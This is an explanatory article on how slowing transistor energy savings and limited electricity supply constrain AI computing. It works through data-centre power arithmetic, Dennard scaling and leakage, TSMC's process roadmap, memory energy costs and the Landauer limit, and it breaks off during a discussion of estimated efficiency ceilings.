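# Chip miniaturisation and electricity supply as limits on AI computing, and what the energy costs mean for society

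## How computing, chips and electricity are linked

Chips in data centres do the arithmetic behind every chatbot answer, and each step turns a little electrical energy into heat. The amount of calculation an AI system uses, or has available, is usually called compute. Developers have increased compute steeply for more than a decade because models built with more of it have tended to perform better.

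AI computing can keep growing in two main ways. Chips can do more work per unit of electricity, or more electricity can reach the chips. A common argument is that both are getting harder. For decades chipmakers saved energy by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that chips are made of, but shrinking them further now saves less. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, while AI's demand for power doubles in about a year. If that is right, electricity supply will limit how fast AI can grow, and people who share a grid with data centres will pay part of the cost. Judging the argument requires distinguishing some quantities that news coverage often confuses.

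### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one second is a joule, and one kilowatt (1,000 watts) for one hour is a kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill. The larger units, each 1,000 times the last, are megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW) for power, and megawatt-hours, gigawatt-hours (GWh) and terawatt-hours (TWh) for energy.

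A data centre's power and energy needs run into different obstacles. Its peak power determines how large a grid connection and how many transformers and generators it needs, while its energy use determines how much fuel is burned over the year to supply it.

A power plant's capacity is likewise the most it can supply at one moment, and its generation is what it produces over a period. In *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the example of a 100 MW plant, which at full output makes 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. Most plants make far less than their maximum. According to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, the country had about 1,281 GW of large-scale capacity at the end of 2025 and generated about 4,429 TWh that year. At full output all year, those plants would have made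 about 11,200 TWh, so the fleet averaged about 39% of its maximum.

Only some of the other 61% could be used for AI, and only at some hours. Wind and solar plants produce power when the weather allows, and many gas and oil plants exist to cover a few hours of peak demand, when a data centre running day and night would need them too.

### Training and inference

AI uses electricity for training and inference. In training, chips process an enormous body of text or images and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a leading ("frontier") model is a single job in which tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results for months, traditionally at one site. Inference consists of many small jobs that an operator can send to whichever data centre has room.

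Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot reply takes around 10¹⁴, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. A model therefore has to give about a trillion replies before inference has used as much computation as training.

A third use of computing is the experiments and discarded models that come before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

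Nobody outside the AI companies knows well how the industry's computing is split between development and inference. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference probably dominates across the industry, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which reports that training xAI's Grok 4 took only about 0.2% of the electricity AI used in 2025. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares one final training run with the whole industry's use and leaves out the experiments.

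### From watts to calculations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a number. A chip's speed is a rate, FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Four quantities connect compute to electricity:

**compute = power × energy efficiency × time × utilisation**

Energy efficiency here means the FLOP a chip can perform per joule. A watt is a joule per second, so multiplying power by time gives joules, and multiplying joules by FLOP per joule gives FLOP. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves in practice. The equation is true by definition, so if compute rises, at least one of the four terms must have risen.

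A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard AI chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones, so a change of format can look like a large gain in efficiency. Utilisation never gets near 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, gives 30–40% as typical for large training runs.

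A data centre draws far more power than its AI chips do. Each server also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking parts and fans, and network switches link the servers together. The building needs cooling, and some electricity is lost when equipment converts it from the grid's high voltage to the low voltage that chips use. Epoch AI estimates this overhead for a site at peak operation, mostly from Nvidia's specifications. Servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their AI chips, all the computing equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips, so only about 41% of the electricity reaches them. The ratio of the whole site's power use to the computing equipment's, here 1.4, is called power usage effectiveness (PUE).

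This is also why a phrase like "a one-gigawatt data centre" is ambiguous, since it may refer to the computing equipment or to the whole site. OpenAI has disclosed the size of its computing fleet in gigawatts, which could mean either, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns a 90% probability to the equipment-only reading.

A server's power rating also differs from its actual use. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data for servers with eight H100s. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kW, but the highest average power draw across nine training workloads was 7.8 kW, or 76% of the rating. Energy use is commonly estimated by multiplying the rating by hours of use, and these estimates differed from the measured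 figures by 27–37%.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, runs at 40% utilisation, and uses 1.4 kW including all overheads. These are illustrative round numbers, close to those of an H100.

1. Each chip achieves 40% of 10¹⁵, which is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
2. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over the run.
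3. Dividing 10²⁶ by that gives about 29,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kW each, they draw about 40 MW.
5. Over 2,400 hours, 40 MW comes to about 97 GWh.

The size of the run is realistic, though perhaps slightly too large. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

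The answer is proportional to the 1.4 kW assumed for each chip, so that figure needs checking. The highest average that Newkirk and colleagues found works out at 0.97 kW per chip inside the server. Adding 14% for other computing equipment and about 25% for cooling and conversion gives 1.4 kW. But a grid connection has to cover peak demand, which is higher than the average. Using the server's full rating and Epoch AI's peak multipliers gives about 2 kW per chip, so the same run needs a connection of nearly 60 MW. Real sites seem to fall between 1.4 and 2 kW per chip. By EPRI's figures, xAI's data centre in Memphis had a peak capacity of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW each.

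The whole calculation can be checked against Grok 3, which xAI trained at that site with roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 117 days for that, which is consistent with EPRI's statement that frontier training runs now last more than 100 days.

If utilisation falls to 30% and everything else is unchanged, the run needs about 39,000 chips and 54 MW. If the developer instead allows 200 days for the run, the chips and the power halve, to about 14,500 and 20 MW, but the energy stays at 97 GWh. A developer can therefore make do with a smaller grid connection by training for longer, up to a point. The field moves so fast that a slow run produces a dated model, and Epoch AI estimates that the economic limit is about nine months.

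### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the argument goes like this:

1. Shrinking transistors saves less energy than it used to, so gains in energy efficiency are slowing.
2. Growth in compute therefore needs growth in power.
3. The supply of power grows more slowly than AI's demand for it.
4. So power caps AI capacity.
5. Part of the cost falls on people who did not choose it, through their bills, the reliability of their supply or the air they breathe.

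The second step follows from rewriting the equation above in terms of growth rates. In EPRI's calculation for frontier training, compute grows about fourfold a year, runs get 1.26 times longer, and hardware gets 1.4 times more efficient, so power more than doubles each year (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.27).

The power needed for AI computing would grow quickly even if efficiency were improving at its fastest long-run pace on record. Between 1950 and 2000 the efficiency of computers rose by about 55% a year. At that rate, instead of 40%, power would still double every year. If efficiency stopped improving altogether, power would have to grow about 3.2 times a year. The problem comes from the growing demand for computing, though the end of easy miniaturisation would make it a good deal worse.

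EPRI cautions that the terms in the sum affect one another, which complicates using it as a forecast. A developer with more efficient chips may do more computing rather than use less power, especially if power was the constraint. If the length of runs grows more slowly, developers might build bigger data centres or use less compute.

The third step compares two growth rates, which can mislead because AI still uses a small share of the electricity supply, and its use can double several times before the effect on the grid is noticeable. Whether electricity limits AI depends on whether enough new or spare capacity becomes available each year in places where data centres can use it. Repeated doubling would still use up that capacity quickly. EPRI put the power capacity of American AI data centres at about 5 GW in 2025. Eight doublings from there would equal the combined capacity of every large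 power plant in the United States. Nobody expects that to happen, so growth has to slow at some point, but people disagree about when it will slow and whether electricity will be the cause.

### Binding limits, expenses and local shortages

The fourth step makes the strongest claim. In this step, a limit "binds" if relaxing it would let AI capacity grow now, while relaxing the others would not.

The developer in the example has a site that can supply 40 MW. If it owns 40,000 chips, about 11,000 of them sit idle for lack of power. Power is then the binding limit, because another 16 MW would put every chip to work, while more chips would add no computing. If the same developer had 60 MW and 29,000 chips, the binding limit would be chips, and extra grid capacity would go unused. The binding limit can change from one year to the next and can differ between companies in the same year. When a company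 relieves one limit, it usually runs into another.

Electricity may be scarce without being the main limit on AI computing, because other inputs may be scarcer. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, describes simultaneous competition for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital, with a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips likely to last until at least the end of 2027. Later evidence is needed to determine which of these limits AI computing most.

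Electricity can also be a binding limit without being a major expense. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 97 GWh in the example costs just under $10 million. Renting the chips for the same 100 days, at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, costs roughly $100 million to $210 million, which normally includes electricity. This agrees fairly well with *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which put energy at 2–6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. If the price of electricity doubled, a developer would still go ahead.

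People draw opposite conclusions from this. Ostrovsky reasons that companies able to afford the chips can probably afford the power too, so supply will follow. That seems right over several years, but within months companies cannot always buy a grid connection or a turbine that has not been built yet. A shortage of electricity can therefore stop a project even when electricity is a trivial part of the budget. Because it is such a small part, AI developers can also outbid almost anyone else who wants the same electricity.

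Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but more than 20% of Ireland's and over a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data. A full grid in Virginia stops a project there, but it limits AI capacity as a whole only if developers cannot find power elsewhere soon enough. Inference is easier to move than a large training run because it can run almost anywhere.

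The IEA expects new electricity demand to raise prices where supply is already tight. It thinks new demand can lower prices where plants and lines are underused, because more customers then share the fixed costs. Households where local supply is tight could therefore pay more even if AI companies never ran short of power anywhere. This means the fifth step can be true even if the fourth is false, so it needs separate evidence.

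## Why shrinking transistors saves less energy than it used to

Chipmakers used to lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors, and most of the energy savings came from the lower voltage. Since about 2005, they have barely been able to lower it. Transistors still get smaller, but each new generation saves about half as much energy as earlier ones did.

### What it costs to switch a transistor

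In a transistor, current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. The voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns that current on or off. Since the mid-1980s most processors have used CMOS circuits, which pair two opposite types of transistor. One connects the output to ground when the input is high, and the other connects it to the power supply when the input is low. The two don't conduct together, so the circuit draws almost no current except when its output changes between 0 and 1.

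The change costs energy because charge has to fill the output wire and the gates of the transistors it leads to. Capacitance, C, is the amount of charge they hold per volt. To raise them to the supply voltage V, the supply delivers a charge of C × V at a voltage of V, which takes C × V² of energy. Half of it turns into heat on the way, and the other half turns into heat when the output drops back to 0. So for each full cycle:

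**energy = C × V²**

Because the voltage is squared, halving it saves three quarters of the energy, while halving the capacitance saves only half.

Chipmakers made a one-time saving when they moved to CMOS circuits, which cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Older circuits drew power all the time, whereas a CMOS circuit draws it mainly when switching, which is only about 1% of the time.

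### Dennard scaling

In 1974 a team at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing the way it behaves. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, divided every dimension by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate. They also divided every voltage by k and raised the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. Voltage divided by distance then stays the same, so the electric field inside the transistor doesn't change and electrons move through it at the same speed. The rest is arithmetic:

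1. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
2. Current per unit of width stays the same and the width falls by k, so current falls by k.
3. Switching time is the charge to be moved, C × V, divided by the current. Charge falls by k² and current by k, so the transistor switches k times faster.
4. Energy per cycle, C × V², falls by k³.
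5. Power is energy per cycle times cycles per second. Energy falls by k³ and speed rises by k, so power per transistor falls by k².
6. The transistor's area also falls by k², so power per unit of chip area stays constant.

In a typical generation, the length and width of a transistor shrank by a factor (k) of about 1.4. A chip of the same size could then hold about twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, so it did about 2.7 times as much work for the same power.

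To test the rule, the IBM team built two sets of transistors, with gate insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick, so that k was 5. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the measurements from the two sets nearly matched. But the team also noted that thinner wires have more resistance, so they waste a larger share of the supply voltage, and that a signal takes as long as before to cross a scaled-down wire. The small current that flows through a transistor when it is off also didn't scale.

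Chipmakers followed the rule loosely. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, then raised clock speeds more than shrinking the transistors alone allowed. By the early 2000s the hottest processors used close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gave as the limit for air cooling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so designers who wanted to lower the supply voltage without losing speed had to lower the threshold too.

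When a transistor is off, an energy barrier keeps electrons from crossing the channel. Heat gives some electrons more energy than others, so a few always get over, and this leakage grows exponentially as the barrier gets lower:

**leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage ÷ 100 millivolts)**

The 100 millivolts is the National Research Council's approximate figure. The actual value depends on temperature and on how well the gate controls the channel, and shrinking the transistor improves neither. Dennard and colleagues noted this in 1974 and pointed out that leakage would scale with the transistor's other properties only if the chip ran colder.

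For decades, leakage was negligible because threshold voltages were around 800 millivolts. But cutting the threshold from 800 to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage by 100,000. In the early 2000s, as the industry moved from the 130-nanometre to the 90-nanometre generation, leakage became a noticeable part of total power. A higher threshold would reduce it, but the chip would then need a higher supply voltage to keep its speed, and each switching operation would use more energy. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Once chips reached that balance, lowering the voltages further saved little.

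Slides from the National Research Council (2011) put the lowest usable threshold voltage at 200–300 millivolts and the supply voltage at three or more times that, or at least 0.6–0.9 volts. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put the practical minimum slightly lower, at about 0.5 volts, below which circuits become too slow. Lowering the supply from 5 volts to 1 volt cut V² by a factor of 25, but lowering it from 1 volt to 0.5 cuts V² by only a factor of 4.

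With the voltage fixed, the same shrink gives a much worse result:

| Each time dimensions shrink by k = 1.4 | Voltage also falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching cycle | falls by k³ (2.7 times) | falls by k (1.4 times) |
| Switching speed | rises by k | rises by k |
| Power per transistor | falls by k² (2 times) | unchanged |
| Power per unit of chip area | unchanged | rises by k² (2 times) |

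Cooling systems could not keep up with heat that doubled every generation, so chipmakers gave up some of the speed. Clock speeds rose until about 2005, then reached a practical limit near 5 gigahertz, according to *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025). Designers used the extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip (Horowitz, 2014).

Several slow cores use less energy than one fast core to do the same work. In Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, with manufacturing improvements factored out, power grew as speed to the power of 1.73. At that rate, two cores at half speed match one core at full speed while using about 40% less power, if the software can divide the work between them. Most software is hard to divide this way, but the matrix arithmetic in AI models divides easily, which is one reason AI runs on chips with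 thousands of small cores.

Even a chip with many cores may hold more transistors than it can run at once. If heat per unit of area doubles and cooling doesn't improve, only half the chip can run at full speed. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon, and they often fill it with specialised circuits that each run only some of the time.

### How chipmakers keep shrinking

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest contract chipmaker and manufactures most leading AI chips. It calls each generation of its manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a name that implies a size. N2 suggests 2 nanometres and A14 suggests 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, but no part of the transistor has those dimensions. Letters after the number mark variants, so N2P is an improved N2.

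N2 introduced a new shape of transistor. In older designs the gate lay flat on top of the channel. From about 2011 manufacturers made the channel a thin upright fin with the gate around three sides. In N2 the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one completely, so engineers call it a gate-all-around or nanosheet transistor. This gives the gate better control of the channel, so the transistor leaks less at a given threshold, and designers can lower the voltage a little. Yeap and Lin, presenting N2 for TSMC, reported that it used 30% less power than the 3-nanometre generation at the same speed.

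Better gate control can't keep saving energy for long. According to the National Research Council, a typical gate of around 2011 needed about 1.3 times as much voltage as a perfect one to change the barrier by a given amount. Perfect control would reduce the 100 millivolts in the leakage formula to about 77. If the threshold and supply voltages fell in the same proportion, each switch would use about 40% less energy. That is roughly the most that better control could save compared with 2011, and fins and nanosheets have already achieved part of that saving. The limit applies to any transistor that works by raising and lowering an energy barrier, whatever its material.

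Another change moves the power wiring. On an ordinary chip, the wires for both signals and power run in layers above the transistors. Power reaches the transistors through these thin wires, which lose some of the voltage, as the 1974 paper predicted. TSMC's A16 process supplies power from the back of the wafer, through wires that can be thicker because they don't compete with signal wires for space. They lose less voltage, so the chip can run on a lower supply voltage. Intel was the first to sell chips with such a design, according to International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process*.

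TSMC's A16 process is essentially N2P with the power wiring moved to the back of the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), so comparing the two shows the effect of that change. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* reports that A16 uses 15–20% less power than N2P at the same speed, or runs 8–10% faster at the same power. Engineers can refine the wiring in later processes, but they can't repeat the gain from moving it to the back.

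A third option is to print finer circuit patterns. Chipmakers print these patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and "high-NA" machines gather that light over a wider angle, so they can print smaller features in one pass. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process from 2027–2028, while TSMC has no plans to use them through 2029. Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, called the machines "very, very expensive" and said that its engineers were still finding ways to shrink features without them. High-NA machines would improve density more than energy use, because smaller features reduce capacitance but not voltage.

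### Memory and the cost of moving data

A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in on-chip memory called SRAM, which barely shrank for several generations. According to figures in Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*, the number of bits per unit of area rose by only 6% from TSMC's N5 process to N3E and by 11% from N3E to N2. The density of logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic, rose by about 20% over roughly the second step.

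SRAM is harder to shrink than logic because of how it stores a bit. A standard cell has six transistors, four of which form two small circuits that keep each other in the same state. These four transistors have to match closely, but smaller transistors vary more because a difference of a few atoms has a larger effect. Cells that are too small lose their data, especially at low voltage. Better layouts have also made logic denser, but memory cells were already packed about as tightly as possible.

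TSMC expects on-chip memory (SRAM) to become 28% denser in its A14 process, slightly more than the 23% it expects for logic. If it achieves this, on-chip memory will be shrinking again by 2028.

On-chip memory matters for energy use because fetching data from further away takes far more energy than computing with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) collects estimates of the energy used by individual operations, in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules). One 16-bit arithmetic operation uses about 150, sending a single bit across the chip uses 600, and reading a bit from the separate memory chips, called DRAM, uses about 5,000. Sending a 16-bit number across the chip therefore uses about 64 times as much energy as one operation on it, and fetching it from DRAM uses more than 500 times as much.

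Sending a signal along a wire takes energy because, as with switching a transistor, each change of signal has to charge or discharge a capacitance. A wire's capacitance is proportional to its length. Dally put the energy at about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre. Adding takes about 1 femtojoule per bit, so sending a bit a hundredth of a millimetre takes as much energy as adding it. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), memory cells use little more energy than logic does, and most of the energy of a memory access goes into carrying the data in and out.

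Shrinking transistors does little to reduce the energy needed to send data across a chip. The wires inside each small circuit get shorter, but the wires that cross a large AI chip don't, because the chip is still as wide as before. The capacitance of a millimetre of wire hasn't fallen either, and according to the National Research Council it rose slightly as wires moved closer together.

An H100 at its peak uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation. If the arithmetic takes 150 femtojoules, about four fifths of the chip's energy goes to everything else, such as moving data, memory, control and leakage. This share is only approximate because the two figures come from different sources.

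### TSMC's roadmap

TSMC states the gain from each process as the power saved when a chip runs at the same speed as before:

| Process | Compared with | Power saved at equal speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | N3E | 36% | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 15–20% | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 8–10% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 25–30% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2P, with mixed cells in both | 23% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | about 5% | 2029 |
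| A12 | A16 | not disclosed | 2029 |

The date for A16 is the least settled. TSMC said in April 2026 that the process would be ready that year, with volume production in 2027 depending on customers, but a press report in August put the start of mass production in the last quarter of 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reports that A14 uses 23% less power than N2P and, in a separate figure, that it is 50% more energy efficient. Using 23% less power for the same work means doing 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.30 times as much work per joule, a gain of only 30%. Most of the difference comes from the baseline. The 23% compares A14 with an N2P that has NanoFlex, TSMC's option for mixing fast and low-power circuit cells, while the 50% compares it with an N2P that doesn't. NanoFlex alone makes N2P 12% more efficient, and dividing 1.50 by 1.12 gives 1.34, close to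 1.30. The 23% is the better measure of the new transistors, since the 50% includes a design method that N2P chips can also use.

N2P and A14 are about two years apart, so a 30% gain between them is about 14% a year. Comparing A14 with the original N2, which entered production in 2025, gives 10–13% a year.

These rates fit an older estimate. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC said that performance per watt used to improve by a factor of 2.8 per generation, when each generation lowered the voltage, and that the gain had since dropped to a factor of about 1.3. If a generation lasts two years, the annual improvement fell from about 67% to 14%.

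However, A14 is mainly a process for phones and personal devices. TSMC now plans a new process for those every year and one for AI and other heavy computing every two years, so many AI chips will probably go from A16 to A12. TSMC (2026) describes A12 as A14 with backside power. The company hasn't published A12's energy savings, but Tom's Hardware expects them to resemble those of A14 over N2, which would mean 15–20% a year. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC has also forecast that logic cells for heavy computing will become 2.3 times more efficient between N3P and A12. N3P entered production in late 2024, so that is about 18% a year, but it includes improvements in design as well as manufacturing. If TSMC meets its targets, a fair range for AI chips is 14–18% a year for the rest of the decade.

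### Why AI chips have improved faster than their transistors

The energy efficiency of AI chips as a whole has improved much faster than that of their transistors. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found for Epoch AI that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. If transistors account for a gain of 14–18% a year, other improvements must account for 19–23% a year, since the gains multiply.

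Part of the gap exists because the 40% figure describes an earlier period, when new processes saved more power. TSMC says N7 uses 55% less power than N16, which came out about three years earlier. That is an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. Most of the rest of the gap comes from improvements in chip design, some of which will be hard to repeat.

Specialised circuits save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. An ordinary processor spends most of its energy fetching and decoding instructions. In Dally's figures, a processor instruction takes about 250 picojoules, of which a 16-bit addition uses 0.03. Graphics chips have less overhead, but an instruction for a single multiply-and-add still used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia's tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, cut this overhead to 22% of the arithmetic's energy for 16-bit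 numbers and 16% for 8-bit integers. For 16-bit numbers, the combined energy of the arithmetic and the instruction fell about seventeenfold.

The National Research Council recommended chips built for a single task in 2011, when they were already about 1,000 times more efficient than general-purpose ones. It worried that few markets were large enough to pay for designing them, but the AI market has turned out to be large enough. Removing the remaining 22% overhead, however, would save only another 18% of the energy. Chips built for one kind of AI model could still gain some efficiency in other ways, but they could become useless if developers change the model.

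A number with half as many bits takes half the energy to move and about a quarter of the energy to multiply. Dally presented a test chip that did 39 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit numbers and 96 trillion with 4-bit ones. Simply rounding a language model's numbers to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on a reading test by at least 80 percentage points. When the chip gave each group of 64 numbers its own scale factor, the loss was at most 1.1 points.

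Rahman gives the efficiency of the leading chips for 16-bit numbers, so savings from 8-bit and 4-bit formats come on top of those figures. AI developers who use these smaller formats have gained more than the trend suggests. But this source of savings has the clearest limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Each halving also makes it harder to keep the model accurate.

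Manufacturers can shorten the distance that data travels by putting processors and memory close together in one package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. For 2028 it plans one 14 times that area, which would hold about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. It is also moving the parts that turn electrical signals into light off the circuit board and into the package, which it says doubles their power efficiency.

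Of the three, packaging seems to have the most room left for improvement, since it reduces the energy used to move data, which shrinking transistors barely changes. In Dally's figures, reading a word takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the circuit, 50 from a larger memory on the same chip, and 640 from DRAM outside the chip, so keeping data closer to the circuit can save a lot of energy. The main obstacle is heat, because stacked chips are harder to cool.

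Designers can also save energy by running circuits at a lower voltage, which makes them slower. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts halves the energy per operation, but doing the same work in the same time then takes more chips. Chips cost many times more than the electricity they use, so this is attractive only to companies that can't get enough power.

The 40% trend therefore comes partly from savings that are nearly used up, although it hasn't visibly slowed yet. Dally thought in 2023 that "several orders of magnitude" of improvement remained, but said progress was getting harder. If design improvements ran out and chips gained only the 14% a year from their transistors, power for frontier training would have to grow about 2.8 times a year, instead of EPRI's 2.3, to keep compute growing at the same pace.

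## How much more efficient chips can become before physics stops them

Conventional chips could eventually do 50 to 1,000 times as much work per joule as the best chips of 2023, according to the most detailed estimate of the physical limit. Researchers who consider only the transistors expect about a tenfold improvement. The estimates differ partly in their physics and partly in what they include. None of them implies that improvement has to stop this decade, but even the largest estimated gain would offset only a few years of growth in AI computing at the present rate.

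### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information. The derivation uses entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in:

1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
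2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before. Only one state is left, and the bit's entropy falls to zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q ÷ T when they absorb heat Q. So Q must be at least **kT ln 2**.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the Landauer limit.

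The Landauer limit applies to each bit of information lost. Many operations lose less than a full bit, so their minimum energy is lower, and a circuit that loses no information has no such minimum. A NAND gate, from which engineers can build any digital circuit, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit keeps one input alongside the output, the four equally likely input combinations lead to three possible results, one of them twice as likely as each of the others, and the circuit loses half a bit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) therefore puts the minimum for this gate at 0.35 kT, half the Landauer limit.

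### Why working chips stay far above the limit

At its peak an H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, some 240 million times the Landauer limit. The gap has several parts, shown here in attojoules (thousandths of a femtojoule):

| | Energy (attojoules) | Times the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 0.003 | |
| Switching once, reliably | 0.4 | 140 |
| Switching a modern transistor | 30–50 | about 100 |
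| 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150,000 | about 4,000 |
| Same operation, with everything else on the chip | about 700,000 | about 5 |

The factor of 140 arises because heat makes electrons move at random. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2 that is one half, so the bit's value would be random. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives it about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances of an error every second. With barriers of 50 kT it would make an error about every 35 seconds, and with barriers of 100 kT practically never. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the floor for ordinary logic at about 100 kT. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so their chips could in principle go lower.

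A real transistor uses about 100 times more than this floor because its gate has to be large enough, and its voltage high enough, to drive other transistors quickly. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads for the newest type, and charging that to 0.7 volts takes about 31 attojoules. One arithmetic operation involves thousands of these transistors and the wires between them.

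A comparison with the Landauer limit means little unless it specifies the unit of computation. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times above the limit, a far larger gap than the H100's 240 million, because its figure is for producing a token (a word or piece of a word), which takes around 10¹² operations. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, notes that bit erasures per joule and FLOP per joule are also different units, since one FLOP changes many bits.

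### An estimate of the ceiling

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 how efficient an ideal conventional chip could be. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* they assume a digital chip at room temperature that does 4-bit arithmetic, keeps its memory separate from its logic, and turns all its switching energy into heat. They consider losses from transistors, wires and leakage.

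For transistors, the loss is the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. For wires, it is capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage squared. The researchers gave each input a range:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
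| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch, equal to about 7 to 240 kT, comes from earlier studies of how reliable a switch has to be.

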